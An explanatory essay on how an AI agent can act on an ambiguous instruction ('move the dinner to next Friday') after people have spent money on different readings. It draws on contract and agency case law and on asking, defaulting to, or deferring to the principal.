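# How AI agents should act on an ambiguous instruction when people have relied on different readings

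## The problem and a worked case

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for someone, such as booking a room, paying an invoice or sending messages. People instruct these agents in ordinary language, which is often ambiguous. The problem is harder when several people have read the same instruction differently and spent money based on their readings, because whichever reading the agent acts on, someone's money is wasted. Courts have dealt with such disputes between people since the nineteenth century, mostly under contract law and agency law (the rules about people who act on behalf of others). More recently, researchers have begun to test how language models respond to unclear instructions.

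A small case contains most of the problem. On Monday 1 June 2026 Dana, a company's head of events, writes to the company's AI agent, copying the caterer and the sales lead: "Move the supplier dinner to next Friday." That can mean 5 June or 12 June. The caterer takes it to mean 12 June and by Tuesday has paid €1,800 for staff that evening. The sales lead takes it to mean 5 June and has paid €2,600 for guests' flights. As far as the agent knows, neither can get the money back. The agent has to confirm a venue before its hold, a temporary reservation, lapses at 17:00 on Tuesday. A dinner on a date Dana did not mean costs a further €3,000. The total losses are therefore:

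| | Dana meant 5 June | Dana meant 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner on 5 June | €1,800 | €4,800 |
| Dinner on 12 June | €5,600 | €2,600 |

### Two readings of "next Friday"

A reading is one of the meanings an instruction can reasonably have. Dana's message has two, and neither the caterer nor the sales lead was careless. The Christian Science Monitor's *Schedulers stumble over what 'next' week means* attributes the confusion to where people start counting. Some count from the current day, so on a Monday they take "next Friday" to mean the Friday of that week. Others count from the current week, so they call that day "this Friday" and use "next Friday" for the one a week later. The article associates the first habit with southern England and the second with Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States, though neighbours can differ too.

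Age matters too, at least in Britain. YouGov's *Younger Britons back 'this weekend', but older folks prefer 'next weekend'* reports that, when asked on a Monday and Tuesday what they would call the coming weekend, 56% of people said "next weekend" and 40% said "this weekend". Among those aged 18 to 29, 59% said "this weekend". These percentages may not hold for Fridays, but they make it hard to call either habit a mistake. Curzan and Hector (2017), a linguist and a radio host, asked listeners in Michigan whether "next Friday", said on 5 February, means the 10th or the 17th.

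Dana also wrote on a Monday, four days before the nearest Friday, when "next" is especially ambiguous. In an undergraduate essay, *See you next Tuesday*, Wohlin (2019) varied the number of days between the day of speaking and the nearest day the phrase could refer to. Participants found "next" most ambiguous when the gap was three to four days and least ambiguous when it was one.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

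Philosophers use "ambiguity" more narrowly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes it as a property of signs that have several legitimate interpretations. The meaning of "next" also depends on the day it is used, much as the meaning of "I" depends on the speaker, but that did not cause the problem here. Everyone knew that Dana wrote on 1 June, and "next" could still mean either of two dates.

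An instruction can also be unclear because it is vague or leaves something out. In *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, the legal theorist Lawrence Solum (2010) calls a term in a legal text ambiguous if it has more than one sense and vague if it has borderline cases, and he treats silence on a point as a gap. If Dana had written "move the dinner to early June", the phrase "early June" would have been vague. The 2nd is clearly early and the 29th clearly is not, but no rule of English settles whether the 11th counts. Dana's actual message has a gap, because it doesn't say what time the dinner starts.

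These differences determine what asking Dana can achieve. Speakers can clear up an ambiguity by saying which sense they meant, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out, they cannot settle a borderline case this way because the word has no sharp boundary. "Which Friday did you mean?" normally has a true answer already, but Dana would have to make a new decision to answer "Does the 11th count as early June?" Solum similarly distinguishes interpretation, which recovers what the words mean, from construction, which gives a text its effect and has to draw on reasons from outside the language. On this account, context usually resolves ambiguity, while vagueness and gaps call for construction.

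Solum allows for exceptions when the evidence of context is too thin or when the drafters chose ambiguous words on purpose to hide a disagreement. Similarly, Dana may have repeated someone else's phrase on Monday without looking at a calendar, in which case there is no intended date for the agent to discover.

Lawyers also divide ambiguities by where they appear. A patent ambiguity is visible in the instruction's wording. Arkansas Courts describe it as one where merely reading the document shows that the reader needs more information to tell which thing or person the writer meant. A latent ambiguity appears only when someone applies the words to the facts. The standard example is the Court of Exchequer's *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), about a sale of 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". The contract's wording looks clear, but two ships named Peerless left Bombay, one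 in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it, saying they had meant the October one.

"Next Friday" fits neither category neatly. In the Massachusetts Circuit Court case *Peisch v. Dickson* (1815), Justice Joseph Story described an intermediate class of ambiguity, in which the words have a settled meaning but allow two interpretations, depending on what the parties had in mind. His example was "freight", which can mean the goods on board a ship or the ship's earnings. Dana's phrase belongs in the same class because its ambiguity is obvious, but only to readers who know both ways of counting.

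For an agent, the distinction matters mainly for detection. An agent can find a patent ambiguity by reading carefully, but to find a latent one it has to check the words against calendars, bookings and replies. If the company had two supplier dinners in the diary, "the supplier dinner" would be latently ambiguous, and the agent could not tell from the sentence alone. In Dana's case, even software that missed the problem on Monday can detect it from the payments, because staff for the 12th and flights for the 5th cannot be for the same dinner.

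### Principals and agents

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. Here the principal is the company, and Dana instructs the agent on its behalf. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a similar chain in banking, where the client is the wealth manager's principal and the manager is the AI system's principal. Dana is in the manager's position, answering to the company and directing the software.

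In law, "agent" has an older and stricter meaning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, one that carries a duty of loyalty. It arises when a principal agrees that another person shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person consents. Agency also affects outsiders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses a definition from Australian case law, under which agency is one person's capacity to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) separates the inward-looking part of the subject, the duties that principal and agent owe each other, from the outward-looking part, the agent's dealings with everyone else.

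An agent has actual authority to act for a principal when it reasonably understands that the principal wants it to do so. It has apparent authority when the principal has led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. The agent can then bind the principal even without actual authority.

It is doubtful whether an AI agent is an agent in this legal sense. American law has so far treated a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. *AI Agents are not ready* also objects that trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape the software's behaviour, so there is no clear single principal; that the software cannot fulfil duties such as loyalty and obedience; and that liability does not deter it. But the rules of agency can still be good rules for an AI system to follow, even if no court would ever treat it as an agent bound by them.

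There is some reason to expect one. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer science and law both have well-developed ways of handling instructions that specify too little, but computer scientists have given much less thought to loyalty and to third parties. The caterer is a third party. Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, including discretion and unequal information, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act so fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. If those remedies are weak, more depends on the rules the agent follows. The wording of instructions may also matter more. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) suggests that once AI agents handle transactions, courts might determine what the parties intended from what each principal told its agent. A loose sentence like Dana's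 would then be evidence of what the company had agreed to.

### What reliance changes

Reliance means spending, committing or giving up something because of what one believes an instruction or promise means. The American Law Institute uses the term "detrimental change in position". Anyone who has acted on a reading is a relying party, whether outside the principal's organisation, like the caterer, or inside it, like the sales lead.

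On Monday, before anyone had paid, choosing the right date would have cost nothing and choosing the wrong one would have cost €3,000. An answer from Dana would have removed the whole risk. On Tuesday, an answer can still prevent the €3,000 loss, but €1,800 will be wasted if the dinner takes place on 5 June, and €2,600 if it takes place on 12 June. Both sums have already been paid, and which one is wasted depends on the agent's next step.

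Reliance also means that the date Dana meant may no longer be the date that does the least damage, as it was on Monday. With the actual sums, the two are still the same, because the payments differ by only €800 and missing Dana's date costs €3,000. Suppose instead that the flights had cost €5,000 and that Dana meant 12 June. Holding the dinner on the 12th would then waste €5,000, while holding it on the 5th would cost €4,800, including the €3,000 for missing Dana's date, so an agent that knew which date Dana meant would still not know which to choose.

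### Deciding beforehand and judging afterwards

Most of the law on ambiguous words comes from courts, which are in a very different position from the agent. When the Peerless dispute reached the Court of Exchequer, the cotton had already arrived in Liverpool and the buyers had refused it. The court could not change which ship had carried the cotton. It could only allocate the loss by deciding whether the buyers were liable for their refusal, and it gave judgment for the buyers.

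A court has more time and evidence than the agent. In *Peisch v. Dickson*, a jury in 1815 considered a document from April 1811, with 6,180 rix-dollars at stake and counsel on each side arguing for a reading. Story was inclined to admit evidence of the circumstances in which the merchants had made their contract, while keeping the right to tell the jury to disregard it. The agent has until 17:00 to act, and its only evidence is Dana's sentence, two payments that support opposite readings, and whatever is in the company's files, none of it tested by cross-examination.

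The agent's advantage is that the €3,000 loss has not yet occurred and it may be able to message the person who wrote the sentence. Story thought that when a contract's language was too doubtful for any settled construction, a court that brought in outside evidence would be creating the contract by making a choice for a party who had not made it. He thought courts had no authority to do that. An agent with the same concern can go back to Dana, who can make the choice.

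The possible outcomes differ too. Counsel for the buyers in the Peerless case argued that the two sides had never agreed on the same thing, so there was no binding contract. The agent has no equivalent outcome. At 17:00 it will have confirmed 5 June, confirmed 12 June, or lost its hold on the venue, which is what happens if it does nothing. It also cannot order anyone to compensate the caterer.

A court may later have to judge the conduct of a human agent in the AI's place. Judging it by hindsight would be unfair, and the law makes some allowance for this. Under the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes "at the time of taking action". An agent that picks 5 June on good grounds has not acted without authority merely because Dana turns out to have meant the 12th.

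### Asking, adopting a default and deferring

The agent has three options before the deadline. It can ask someone who knows what the instruction meant. It can adopt a default, the reading or action it takes when nobody has settled the meaning. Or it can defer to a person entitled to choose between the readings.

Asking and deferring are easy to confuse because both usually involve a message to a person. An agent that sends "Which date did you mean on Monday?" is asking for a fact, and it acts on the reply. An agent that sends "The caterer has paid for the 12th and the sales lead for the 5th; which date should it be?" is deferring the decision to the recipient, who may weigh the payments, go against the original meaning or pick a third date. The two messages may need different recipients. Only Dana knows what Dana meant, but the right to weigh the caterer's loss against the sales lead's might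 belong to someone more senior.

Each response has drawbacks. Asking a question takes up Dana's attention and some of the time before 17:00, and the sales lead may book hotel rooms while the agent waits. Asking is more useful when the agent is more likely to go wrong without an answer and when the error would cost more. Acting on a default avoids delay but may be wrong, and the best default depends on how probable each reading is as well as on the sums in the table. Deferring puts the decision in the right hands, but it doesn't help if that person can't be reached in time, for example because they are on a plane until 18:00.

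The agent can combine a question, an offer to defer and a default in one message. At 11:00 it might write to Dana, set out both dates and both payments, ask which date Dana meant, invite Dana to choose differently in view of the payments, and say which date it will confirm at 16:30 if Dana hasn't replied. The agent could also ask the venue to extend the hold, a default action that commits the company to neither reading and gives Dana more time to reply. Or, if the venue allows free cancellation, it could book first and ask afterwards.

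## Whose reading the law upholds

When two people understand the same words differently, judges ask what a reasonable person in the recipient's position, who knew the background, would have taken the words to mean, not what the speaker privately meant. Lawyers call this the objective approach.

An example is *Embry v. Hargadine*, a 1907 Missouri case in Open Casebook's *Formation*. Embry ran the sample department of a dry goods company. Eight days after his contract expired, he told the company's president that he would leave at once unless he got another year. According to Embry, the president told him to go ahead, get his salesmen out and not worry about it. The company dismissed him about ten weeks later. The trial judge told the jury that there was a contract only if both men had intended to make one. The appeal court disagreed, holding that if the conversation went as Embry described,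 there was a contract as long as a reasonable man would have taken the president's answer as a yes and Embry did take it that way.

### A notice with the wrong date

Unlike that conversation, an instruction takes effect without the other person's agreement. The closest contract case is about a one-sided notice, and Estates Gazette's *Mannai Investment Co Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Co Ltd* gives the judgments in full. Mannai rented offices and parking space in London from Eagle Star under two ten-year leases that began on 13 January 1992. Each lease had a clause that let Mannai end it early by giving at least six months' notice, to expire on the third anniversary of that date. After rents fell, Mannai gave notices under these clauses to leave on 12 January 1995, one day too early. Eagle Star argued that the mistake made the notices invalid. In 1997 the House of Lords, then the United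 Kingdom's highest court, held by three votes to two that they were valid.

Lord Steyn, in the majority, thought it irrelevant how Eagle Star itself had understood the notices. A reasonable recipient would have known the terms of the leases, including the only date the tenant could leave, and would have concluded that Mannai wanted to leave on that date and had misstated it by a day. Lord Hoffmann distinguished the dictionary meaning of words from what someone using them would be understood to mean. His example was a man who has bought tickets for himself and a friend for a Beethoven concert on 13 January and tells the friend he will see him at the concert on the 12th. He obviously means the 13th, even if another orchestra is playing Stockhausen in the same hall the night before.

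An AI agent could correct some mistakes in the same way. If Dana had written "Friday 12 May" on 1 June, the agent could safely read "May" as "June". But under Lord Steyn's test, the notice must leave a reasonable recipient in no reasonable doubt about how and when it is to operate. "Next Friday", written on a Monday, leaves such doubt. *Mannai* therefore allows a reader to correct an error that any informed reader would notice, but it doesn't help the reader choose between two plausible readings.

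Dana's message also had several recipients. Lord Hoffmann accepted that readers of some documents, such as those that banks require before paying under a commercial credit, should use little background, because otherwise a document could mean different things to people with different knowledge. He saw no such danger in *Mannai*, where both sides had the lease. But the agent, the caterer and the sales lead don't have the same information. The agent may find an entry for 5 June in the company's calendar, which is good evidence of what Dana meant, but holding the caterer to an entry they could not see would be unfair.

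Background also cannot correct every mistake. In 2019 a landlord in Wales sent a notice to quit to a farmer, Owen Thomas, not knowing that Thomas had transferred the tenancy to his own company three days earlier. Two lower courts held that a reasonable recipient would have read the notice as addressed to the company. In *O G Thomas Amaethyddiaeth CYF & Anor. v Turner & Ors*, Lewison (2022) disagreed, and the rest of the Court of Appeal agreed with him. The landlord had written the name he meant to write, so his mistake was about who held the tenancy, not about the wording. Similarly, if Dana writes "Friday 5 June" wrongly believing that the guests will be in town that day, the agent should tell Dana about the mistake rather than quietly change the date to the one Dana would have chosen with better information.

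### What each side knew

When reasonable recipients would disagree about what the words mean, American courts consider what each side knew about the other's understanding. The American Law Institute set out the rules in its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American contract law that courts often follow. Section 20 deals with whether a contract exists, and section 201, which Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints, deals with what it means. The following table combines the two sections, with A and B as the two sides.

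| What the two sides knew when they made the agreement | Whose meaning prevails |
|---|---|
| A and B meant the same thing | The meaning they shared |
| B knew what A meant, and A did not know that B meant something different | A's |
| B had reason to know what A meant, and A had no reason to know that B meant something different | A's |
| Neither knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant | Neither's, and there may be no contract |
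| Both knew, or both had reason to know, what the other meant | Neither's, and there may be no contract |

A shared meaning prevails even if a stranger would read the words differently. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a contract pays a builder by the square yard of "concrete surface" in a bridge deck. If both sides understood this as the top surface only, the builder gets nothing for the sides and the underside. In the second and third rows, the loss falls on the person better placed to prevent the misunderstanding. Knowing about the difference in meaning counts against a person more than carelessly missing it, because under the second row B is held to A's meaning even if A ought to have noticed the difference.

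In *Joyner v. Adams* (1987), a North Carolina developer owed his landlord back rent of $93,695.75 unless he had developed every lot by an agreed date. One lot had water, sewers and roads but no building. The landlord thought a lot was not "developed" until building work was at least ready to start, while the developer thought it was enough for the lot to be ready to be built on. The trial judge found that they had never agreed on the word's meaning but ruled for the landlord, reading the clause against the developer because he had drafted it. The appeal court sent the case back because the judge had not decided whether either side knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant.

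In *The Effect of Misunderstanding on Contract Formation and Reformation*, Palmer (1966) objected strongly to a draft of these rules. Palmer pointed out that clear words bind people who had no reason to know of any misunderstanding. If a seller means to ask for $1,000 but a clerk mistakenly writes $800 in the telegram, a buyer who accepts without suspecting an error has a contract at $800. Palmer accepted that the result would differ if the buyer had reason to know of the mistake, and that "reason to know" can also help when words have more than one reasonable meaning. Dana's words do have more than one reasonable meaning, so the table still applies to them. When an instruction is clear, an agent should follow its ordinary meaning unless it has reason to suspect a mistake.

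Palmer's other objection was to the second row. Suppose A offers to sell one piece of land, and B accepts, believing the offer describes another. Palmer agreed that if A knows of B's mistake, A should not be able to make B buy the first piece. But he did not think A should automatically have to sell the second, since A can be stopped from profiting from the mistake without being bound to it. The Institute kept the rule anyway.

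### Two ships, stewing chickens and a printing press

The dispute over the two ships named Peerless belongs in the fourth row, because neither the buyers nor the seller knew there was a second ship. Open Textbooks' *Konic International Corporation v. Spokane Computer Services, Inc* traces section 20 to that case and adds that the difference between the sailing times was material, which is why neither side would accept the other's ship. The contract would have stood if the difference had not mattered to anyone.

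Courts used to explain such results by the lack of a "meeting of the minds". Posner (1994), in *Colfax Envelope Corp. v. Local No. 458-3M*, thought this explanation strained, because most contract disputes arise from something the parties failed to foresee, and courts enforce those contracts even though the parties' minds never met on it. He argued that courts release both parties when they have no sensible basis for choosing between the two understandings. That can happen when neither side is to blame, as with the ships, or when both are equally to blame. In *Konic*, a seller quoted "fifty-six twenty", meaning $5,620, and the buyer thought the price was $56.20. Both had been careless, so the court let them abandon the deal.

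The evidence usually favors one reading. In *Frigaliment* (1960), a New York company had sold "chicken" in two sizes to a Swiss importer, who wanted young birds for broiling and frying, but the larger birds were stewing chickens. Judge Henry Friendly found the word ambiguous and considered other evidence of its meaning. Three witnesses from the trade supported the importer, but one of them wrote "broiler" in his own contracts when he wanted broilers. The seller was also new to the trade and did not know of any special usage. The contract mentioned government grading, and the government's regulations counted stewing chickens as chickens. The importer had offered 33 cents a pound when young birds of the larger size cost 35 to 37 cents, so on the importer's reading the seller would have knowingly agreed to lose money.

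Friendly held that the importer, as the party suing, had to prove the narrower meaning of "chicken" and had failed to do so. Under that rule, the party asking for the court's help loses a close case. He did not hold that "chicken" always covers stewing chickens.

The seller testified that when he asked the importer's go-between in New York what kind of chickens were wanted, the man answered "any kind of chickens". The importer objected that this man had no authority to interpret its cable. Friendly replied that the importer could not rely on the cable while disowning the explanation given by the person it had sent the cable to. A company could face a similar argument if the caterer asked its AI agent "So that's the 12th?" and the agent said yes.

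*Colfax* is about a company that could see that terms were ambiguous and accepted them anyway. Colfax, an envelope maker, had two presses that took sheets 78 inches wide. Its agreement with the printers' union required four men on each press for four-colour printing. In 1991 the union sent Colfax a summary of new terms, which listed three men for a four-colour 60-inch press. Colfax's president signed, thinking this covered presses of 60 inches and over. The union meant presses of up to 60 inches. When the corrected full agreement arrived, Colfax argued that the two sides had never agreed, so there was no contract.

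Posner rejected the comparison with the ships. A reasonable person in Colfax's position would have realised that a line about 60-inch presses might not apply to 78-inch ones. Colfax could hope that its reading would win, but it could not sign the agreement and then walk away if its reading lost. People who agree to a visibly ambiguous term accept that a court or arbitrator will decide what it means. The court sent this dispute to an arbitrator.

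This fits awkwardly with the last row of the table, which seems to release both sides whenever both had reason to know of the misunderstanding. Posner responded by limiting the release to latent ambiguities, where the words had reasonably seemed clear to each side. Judge McDade, who heard the case with him, called the approach "rather novel, but realistic". He wrote that a more traditional analysis would have sent the case back to the trial court for evidence on whether there was a contract at all.

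### How courts weigh the evidence

Friendly had to compare very different kinds of evidence. The Restatement ranks them, giving more weight to evidence that more directly concerns the particular people and their agreement. The express words come first, followed by the course of performance, which is how the parties have behaved under the contract in dispute. The course of dealing, which is how they behaved under earlier contracts, comes third, and trade usage comes last.

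Courts consider purpose separately from this ranking. If a court can identify the parties' main purpose, it gives that purpose great weight and may even modify explicit wording to fit it. In another of the Institute's illustrations, a divorced father agrees to make yearly payments for his son until the son enters college, and larger payments while the son is in college. The son finishes school at 19 and joins the army. If the main purpose was to pay for the son's support and education, the father owes nothing for the years the son serves, even though the agreement doesn't state that exception.

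The agent starts with the words, which fit both dates. The dinner's purpose might show which date is right. If the dinner is meant to close a supplier conference that ends on 5 June, for example, that is strong evidence for the 5th. The agent can also search for earlier messages. If Dana has written "next Friday" to this caterer on previous Mondays, and the dinners took place the following week, their past dealings favour the 12th. A usage of the events trade would count for less, and for very little against someone new to the trade. Friendly would have held the seller to a poultry traders' usage only if the seller had actually known of it, or if it had been so well known that a court could assume the seller knew.

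The two payments do not qualify as evidence from performance. Open Casebook reprints the Institute's explanation that this kind of evidence requires repeated occasions on which the other side knew what was happening and could have objected. A single act is not enough, nor are acts by one side only, and conduct that serves a person's own interests deserves no weight. The caterer's €1,800 and the sales lead's €2,600 therefore show what each of them believed, not what Dana meant, and an agent would be wrong to treat the larger payment as a sign of the likelier reading.

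### Text and context

Judges disagree about when they may look beyond the words. The trial judge in *Colfax* found the line about 60-inch presses unambiguous, so she concluded that she could not consider outside evidence. The Institute's rules for interpretation apply whether or not the words look ambiguous. A Seventh Circuit opinion illustrates a middle position, in which the judges discuss objective evidence that seemingly clear words have a latent ambiguity.

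The two dissenting judges in *Mannai* argued for following the text. Lord Goff compared a notice with the wrong date to a key that does not fit the lock. He reasoned that the parties had agreed what kind of notice would end the lease, and this was a different kind, however obvious the tenant's intention. He added that lawyers had drafted many leases on the understanding that the date must be right, and that tenants could easily protect themselves by adding words like "or on the third anniversary". Lord Jauncey asked how large an error a court should correct, and he expected more litigation if nobody could tell in advance.

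Lord Hoffmann argued for admitting context because the strict rule produces results that everyone knows to be wrong. In 1870 a court considered a will that appointed Francis Courtenay Thorpe as executor. This was the name of a twelve-year-old boy, whose father, Francis Corbet Thorpe, was an old friend of the man who made the will. The judge suspected that the man had meant the father but held that he could not look at the facts, so the boy became the executor. Lord Hoffmann also denied that anyone could have relied on the strict rule, since it only let one side profit from the other's slip.

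He and Lord Goff were thinking of different kinds of reliance. A landlord is unlikely to plan around a tenant's future typing errors. But people rely on being able to tell what a document means without investigating what its author knew, and this matters most to those who have only the document. Dana and the agent share the company's files, so the agent has good reason to use them to work out what Dana wanted. The caterer has only the message and whatever else Dana has told them, so an agent should judge the caterer's reading on that basis.

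### Dana, the caterer and the sales lead

The table compares two people at a time. Suppose Dana meant 5 June. If the caterer had already received a programme with that date on it, the caterer had reason to know what Dana meant, and Dana's reading prevails. If the caterer instead replied on Monday, "Fine, I'll book staff for the 12th", and Dana read this and didn't object, Dana knew what the caterer meant, and the caterer's reading prevails.

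Without facts like these, the case falls into one of the last two rows. The last seems to fit better, because a head of events and a caterer both work with dates every day and should know that people use "next Friday" in two ways. It is debatable whether this gives each of them reason to know which date the other meant, but neither reading would prevail under either row. Posner might well add that both took a risk on a phrase they could have clarified with a one-line reply, and that neither can now claim the ambiguity was hidden.

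The sales lead is a colleague of Dana's, so there is no contract between them about the date, but the same questions are still useful. If Dana meant 5 June, the two of them shared a meaning and the sales lead booked the right flights, but that shared meaning does not bind the caterer. If Dana had not objected to the caterer's reply about the 12th, the company could be bound to the caterer for 12 June even though Dana and the sales lead both correctly understood the instruction to mean the 5th. Applying the table to each pair of people can therefore produce different dates for the same dinner.

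Under Section 201, whose meaning prevails also depends on what people knew when they made the agreement. If they made it on Monday, the payments the agent sees on Tuesday cannot change the result.

### From bargains to instructions

A court that finds two readings equally reasonable can declare that there is no contract and release both sides. For the caterer, this would presumably mean that the date change failed and the original booking still stood, which nobody wants. But the agent has to choose a reading, because refusing to choose loses the venue and may waste both payments.

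An instruction also has only one author, whereas a bargain has two sides whose expectations deserve equal protection. Palmer wrote that contract doctrine rests less on moral considerations than on the need for security in business arrangements. That need is a good reason to protect the caterer, who deals with the company from outside. It is a much weaker reason to hold Dana to a reasonable recipient's reading of an instruction to the agent, because the agent has no interest of its own in either date. Between Dana and the agent, the objective approach is a way to estimate what Dana wants. If Dana writes at noon, "I meant the 12th", the agent should not reply that a reasonable recipient would have understood the 5th. Dana can also change the instruction, while a party to a contract usually cannot change its terms alone.

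The rule in *Colfax* applies more strongly to the agent than to Colfax, because Colfax risked its own money, while an agent that notices both readings and silently picks one risks the company's money and possibly the caterer's. If its choice is wrong, the agent cannot defend itself by saying the words were ambiguous, because it knew that when it acted. It would need another justification, such as authority from the company to act on a reasonable reading, and even that would not settle whether the company should compensate the person who relied on the other reading.

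## Which reading an agent may act on

An agent may act on one reading of an instruction only if it has actual authority from its principal to do so. Under section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, that authority covers what the principal has asked for or implied, and any further steps "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone told to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. Similarly, Dana's message allows the AI agent to change the venue booking and tell the guests, although Dana mentioned neither. It is less clear whether the message allows the agent to pick a Friday.

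### The steps in section 2.02

The agent starts with any meaning it knows the principal attaches to the words. Suppose Dana told it in April, "When I write 'next Friday', I mean the Friday of the following week." The agent then has to read Monday's message as 12 June, even if everyone else in the office would read it as the 5th. Contract law is different, because a meaning that only Dana and the agent knew about would not bind the caterer. This rule applies only if the agent knows the principal's meaning rather than merely suspects it. A few old emails in which Dana used the phrase that way would be evidence of that meaning but would not establish it.

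If the agent does not know what the principal meant, it should read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, including the agent's duty of loyalty and any circumstances it has notice of. In law, "notice" usually covers what people should have known as well as what they did know. A temp who joined the company on Monday might reasonably miss a calendar entry for the dinner, but an AI agent with access to the calendar has less excuse because it could have checked in seconds.

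The agent must also genuinely hold the understanding it acts on. In one of Open Casebook's exercises, a photographer named Pat authorises a business manager, Anne, to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and Anne believes this is all she may do. She endorses a cheque with a notice on the back under which endorsement releases all claims against the publisher. Even if another manager might think that releasing claims is part of the job, Anne does not, so on the wording of section 2.02 she probably has no actual authority to release them. Likewise, an AI agent whose best estimate is 5 June cannot justify confirming 12 June by showing that someone else could reasonably have read the message that way.

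Under section 2.02, the relevant moment is when the agent decides how to act, so the agent has to take account of everything it has learned by Tuesday. If Dana writes to the caterer at noon, "See you on the 12th," an agent that settled on 5 June the evening before has to change its mind. The two payments also matter because they may affect what Dana would want the agent to do now.

### Reading for the principal's benefit

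Deborah DeMott, a law professor and the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter, connects interpreting instructions with loyalty. On her account, an agent interprets an instruction in order to carry out the principal's present wishes, and may not use a gap in the instruction for its own ends or a third party's.

Suppose a stable owner hires someone to buy twenty horses over a season and, after twelve, writes "Buy no more horses." The buyer has agreed a price for a mare but signed nothing, and earns a commission on every purchase. The message could mean no horses beyond those already agreed, or none at all. A party to a contract could argue for whichever reading suited it, but the buyer is acting for the owner and cannot choose the first reading to earn the commission or to avoid disappointing the mare's seller. The original order for twenty doesn't support that reading either, because the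 owner has since changed the plan. The buyer has to work out why the owner wants to stop. If the money has run out, for example, the owner can't afford the mare either.

Loyalty also rules out some readings that fit the words. In a story about colonial India that may be a legend, officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An agent told to bring in as many dead cobras as possible could breed them too and still follow the instruction literally, even though the principal obviously wanted fewer snakes.

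In Dana's case, loyalty affects how the agent should count the losses. If the company pays for the flights, it bears the €2,600 loss, as well as the €3,000 loss if the dinner is on the wrong date. The caterer bears the €1,800 loss. Let *p* be the probability that Dana meant 12 June. Counting everyone's money, the expected cost is €1,800 + €3,000*p* for a dinner on 5 June and €5,600 − €3,000*p* for one on 12 June, so 12 June is cheaper if *p* is above about 63%. If the agent leaves out the caterer's €1,800, the expected cost of 5 June falls to €3,000*p*, and the agent should choose 12 June only if *p* is above about 93%.

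On DeMott's account, the agent cannot lower that figure out of sympathy for the caterer. It can count the €1,800 only as far as the company would want, for instance because the company may have to reimburse the caterer or hopes to hire them again.

### The rule in Ireland v. Livingston

English law has a rule more favorable to the agent. It comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872), a dispute between a principal and its agents over a letter of orders. Chief Justice Bertram stated it in *Majeed v. Weiss*, a 1921 case from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. If an instruction has two possible meanings, and the agent "fairly and honestly" interprets it one way and acts on that reading, the principal cannot escape the resulting contract by proving that they intended the other. Both the agent and the other party to the contract can rely on this rule.

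Under the rule, the person who wrote the unclear instruction bears the consequences. The rule can also help outsiders more than it helps the agent, as the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906) shows. International Paper, of New York, sold its paper in Australia through a Sydney firm. Their written agreement required the firm to submit "all contracts" to New York "for approval". The firm agreed to supply paper to James Spicer & Sons, but the paper did not arrive. International Paper argued that it had never approved the contract.

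Chief Justice Griffith thought the clause was "at best ambiguous". It might allow the Sydney firm only to pass on offers, or it might also allow provisional contracts, which would bind International Paper unless it gave notice that it would not perform them. Citing *Ireland v. Livingston*, he held that a court should construe such words in favour of whoever had acted on a reasonable reading of them. He added that if this was right for an agent, it was even more clearly right for a customer who had dealt with the agent. The court sent the case back for a new trial because a jury could have found in Spicer's favour.

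*Ireland v. Livingston* shows which choices a court will forgive, but it is less useful for making the choice, since an agent would have a defence whether it honestly took "next Friday" to mean 5 June or 12 June. The rule also suits an agent that saw only one meaning, but Dana's agent knows there are two and may have a duty to ask before it chooses.

### "You cable Alim renew"

In *Majeed v. Weiss*, the agent asked the wrong person. Abdul Majeed was a merchant in Colombo, and the name "Alim" came from his firm's title. Samuel Weiss was a London merchant who bought from him on behalf of clients. Weiss's representative in India was Gordon Bonas, a 24-year-old who had gone to school with Weiss's son. Early in 1916, cargo space on ships from Colombo was so scarce that Majeed proposed making his offers through Bonas in Calcutta, and Weiss did not object.

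That spring Majeed offered Bonas coconut oil at £57 a ton. Bonas wanted time to consult London, so Majeed agreed to keep an offer of 150 tons open until 5 p.m. on 7 April. Bonas did not cable the offer to London until the 6th. Weiss's acceptance reached Colombo on the 8th, a day late, and Majeed replied that he could no longer get the oil. Weiss wrote that no harm had been done beyond the cost of the cables. But Bonas, apparently without instructions, pressed Majeed to go back to the market and find the oil. Then, over Easter, he offered Weiss 150 tons at £57 10s. in Majeed's name, although the court found no sign that Majeed had made such an offer.

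Weiss replied on 25 April, "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." He meant that buyers had withdrawn over the holidays and that Bonas should get Majeed to renew the offer, after which Weiss would try to find a buyer. Weiss sent the cable to Calcutta while Bonas was in Madras, so Bonas did not see it until 1 May. Majeed had already given in to the pressure. On 29 April he cabled Bonas that he had bought 150 tons "with great difficulty", and asked him to inform London and confirm.

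Bonas did not understand Weiss's cable, so he forwarded it to Majeed and asked what it meant. Majeed answered that he presumed Weiss wanted the oil offer renewed. After receiving this answer, or possibly before, Bonas accepted 150 tons at £57 10s., a purchase of about £8,600. He told Weiss that he had accepted and asked him to confirm. On 2 May Weiss refused because there were no buyers.

Bonas then asked Majeed to cancel, but Majeed replied that he had already bought the goods. About 48 tons went to Calcutta during May. In July Bonas shipped them on to London, where Weiss took delivery.

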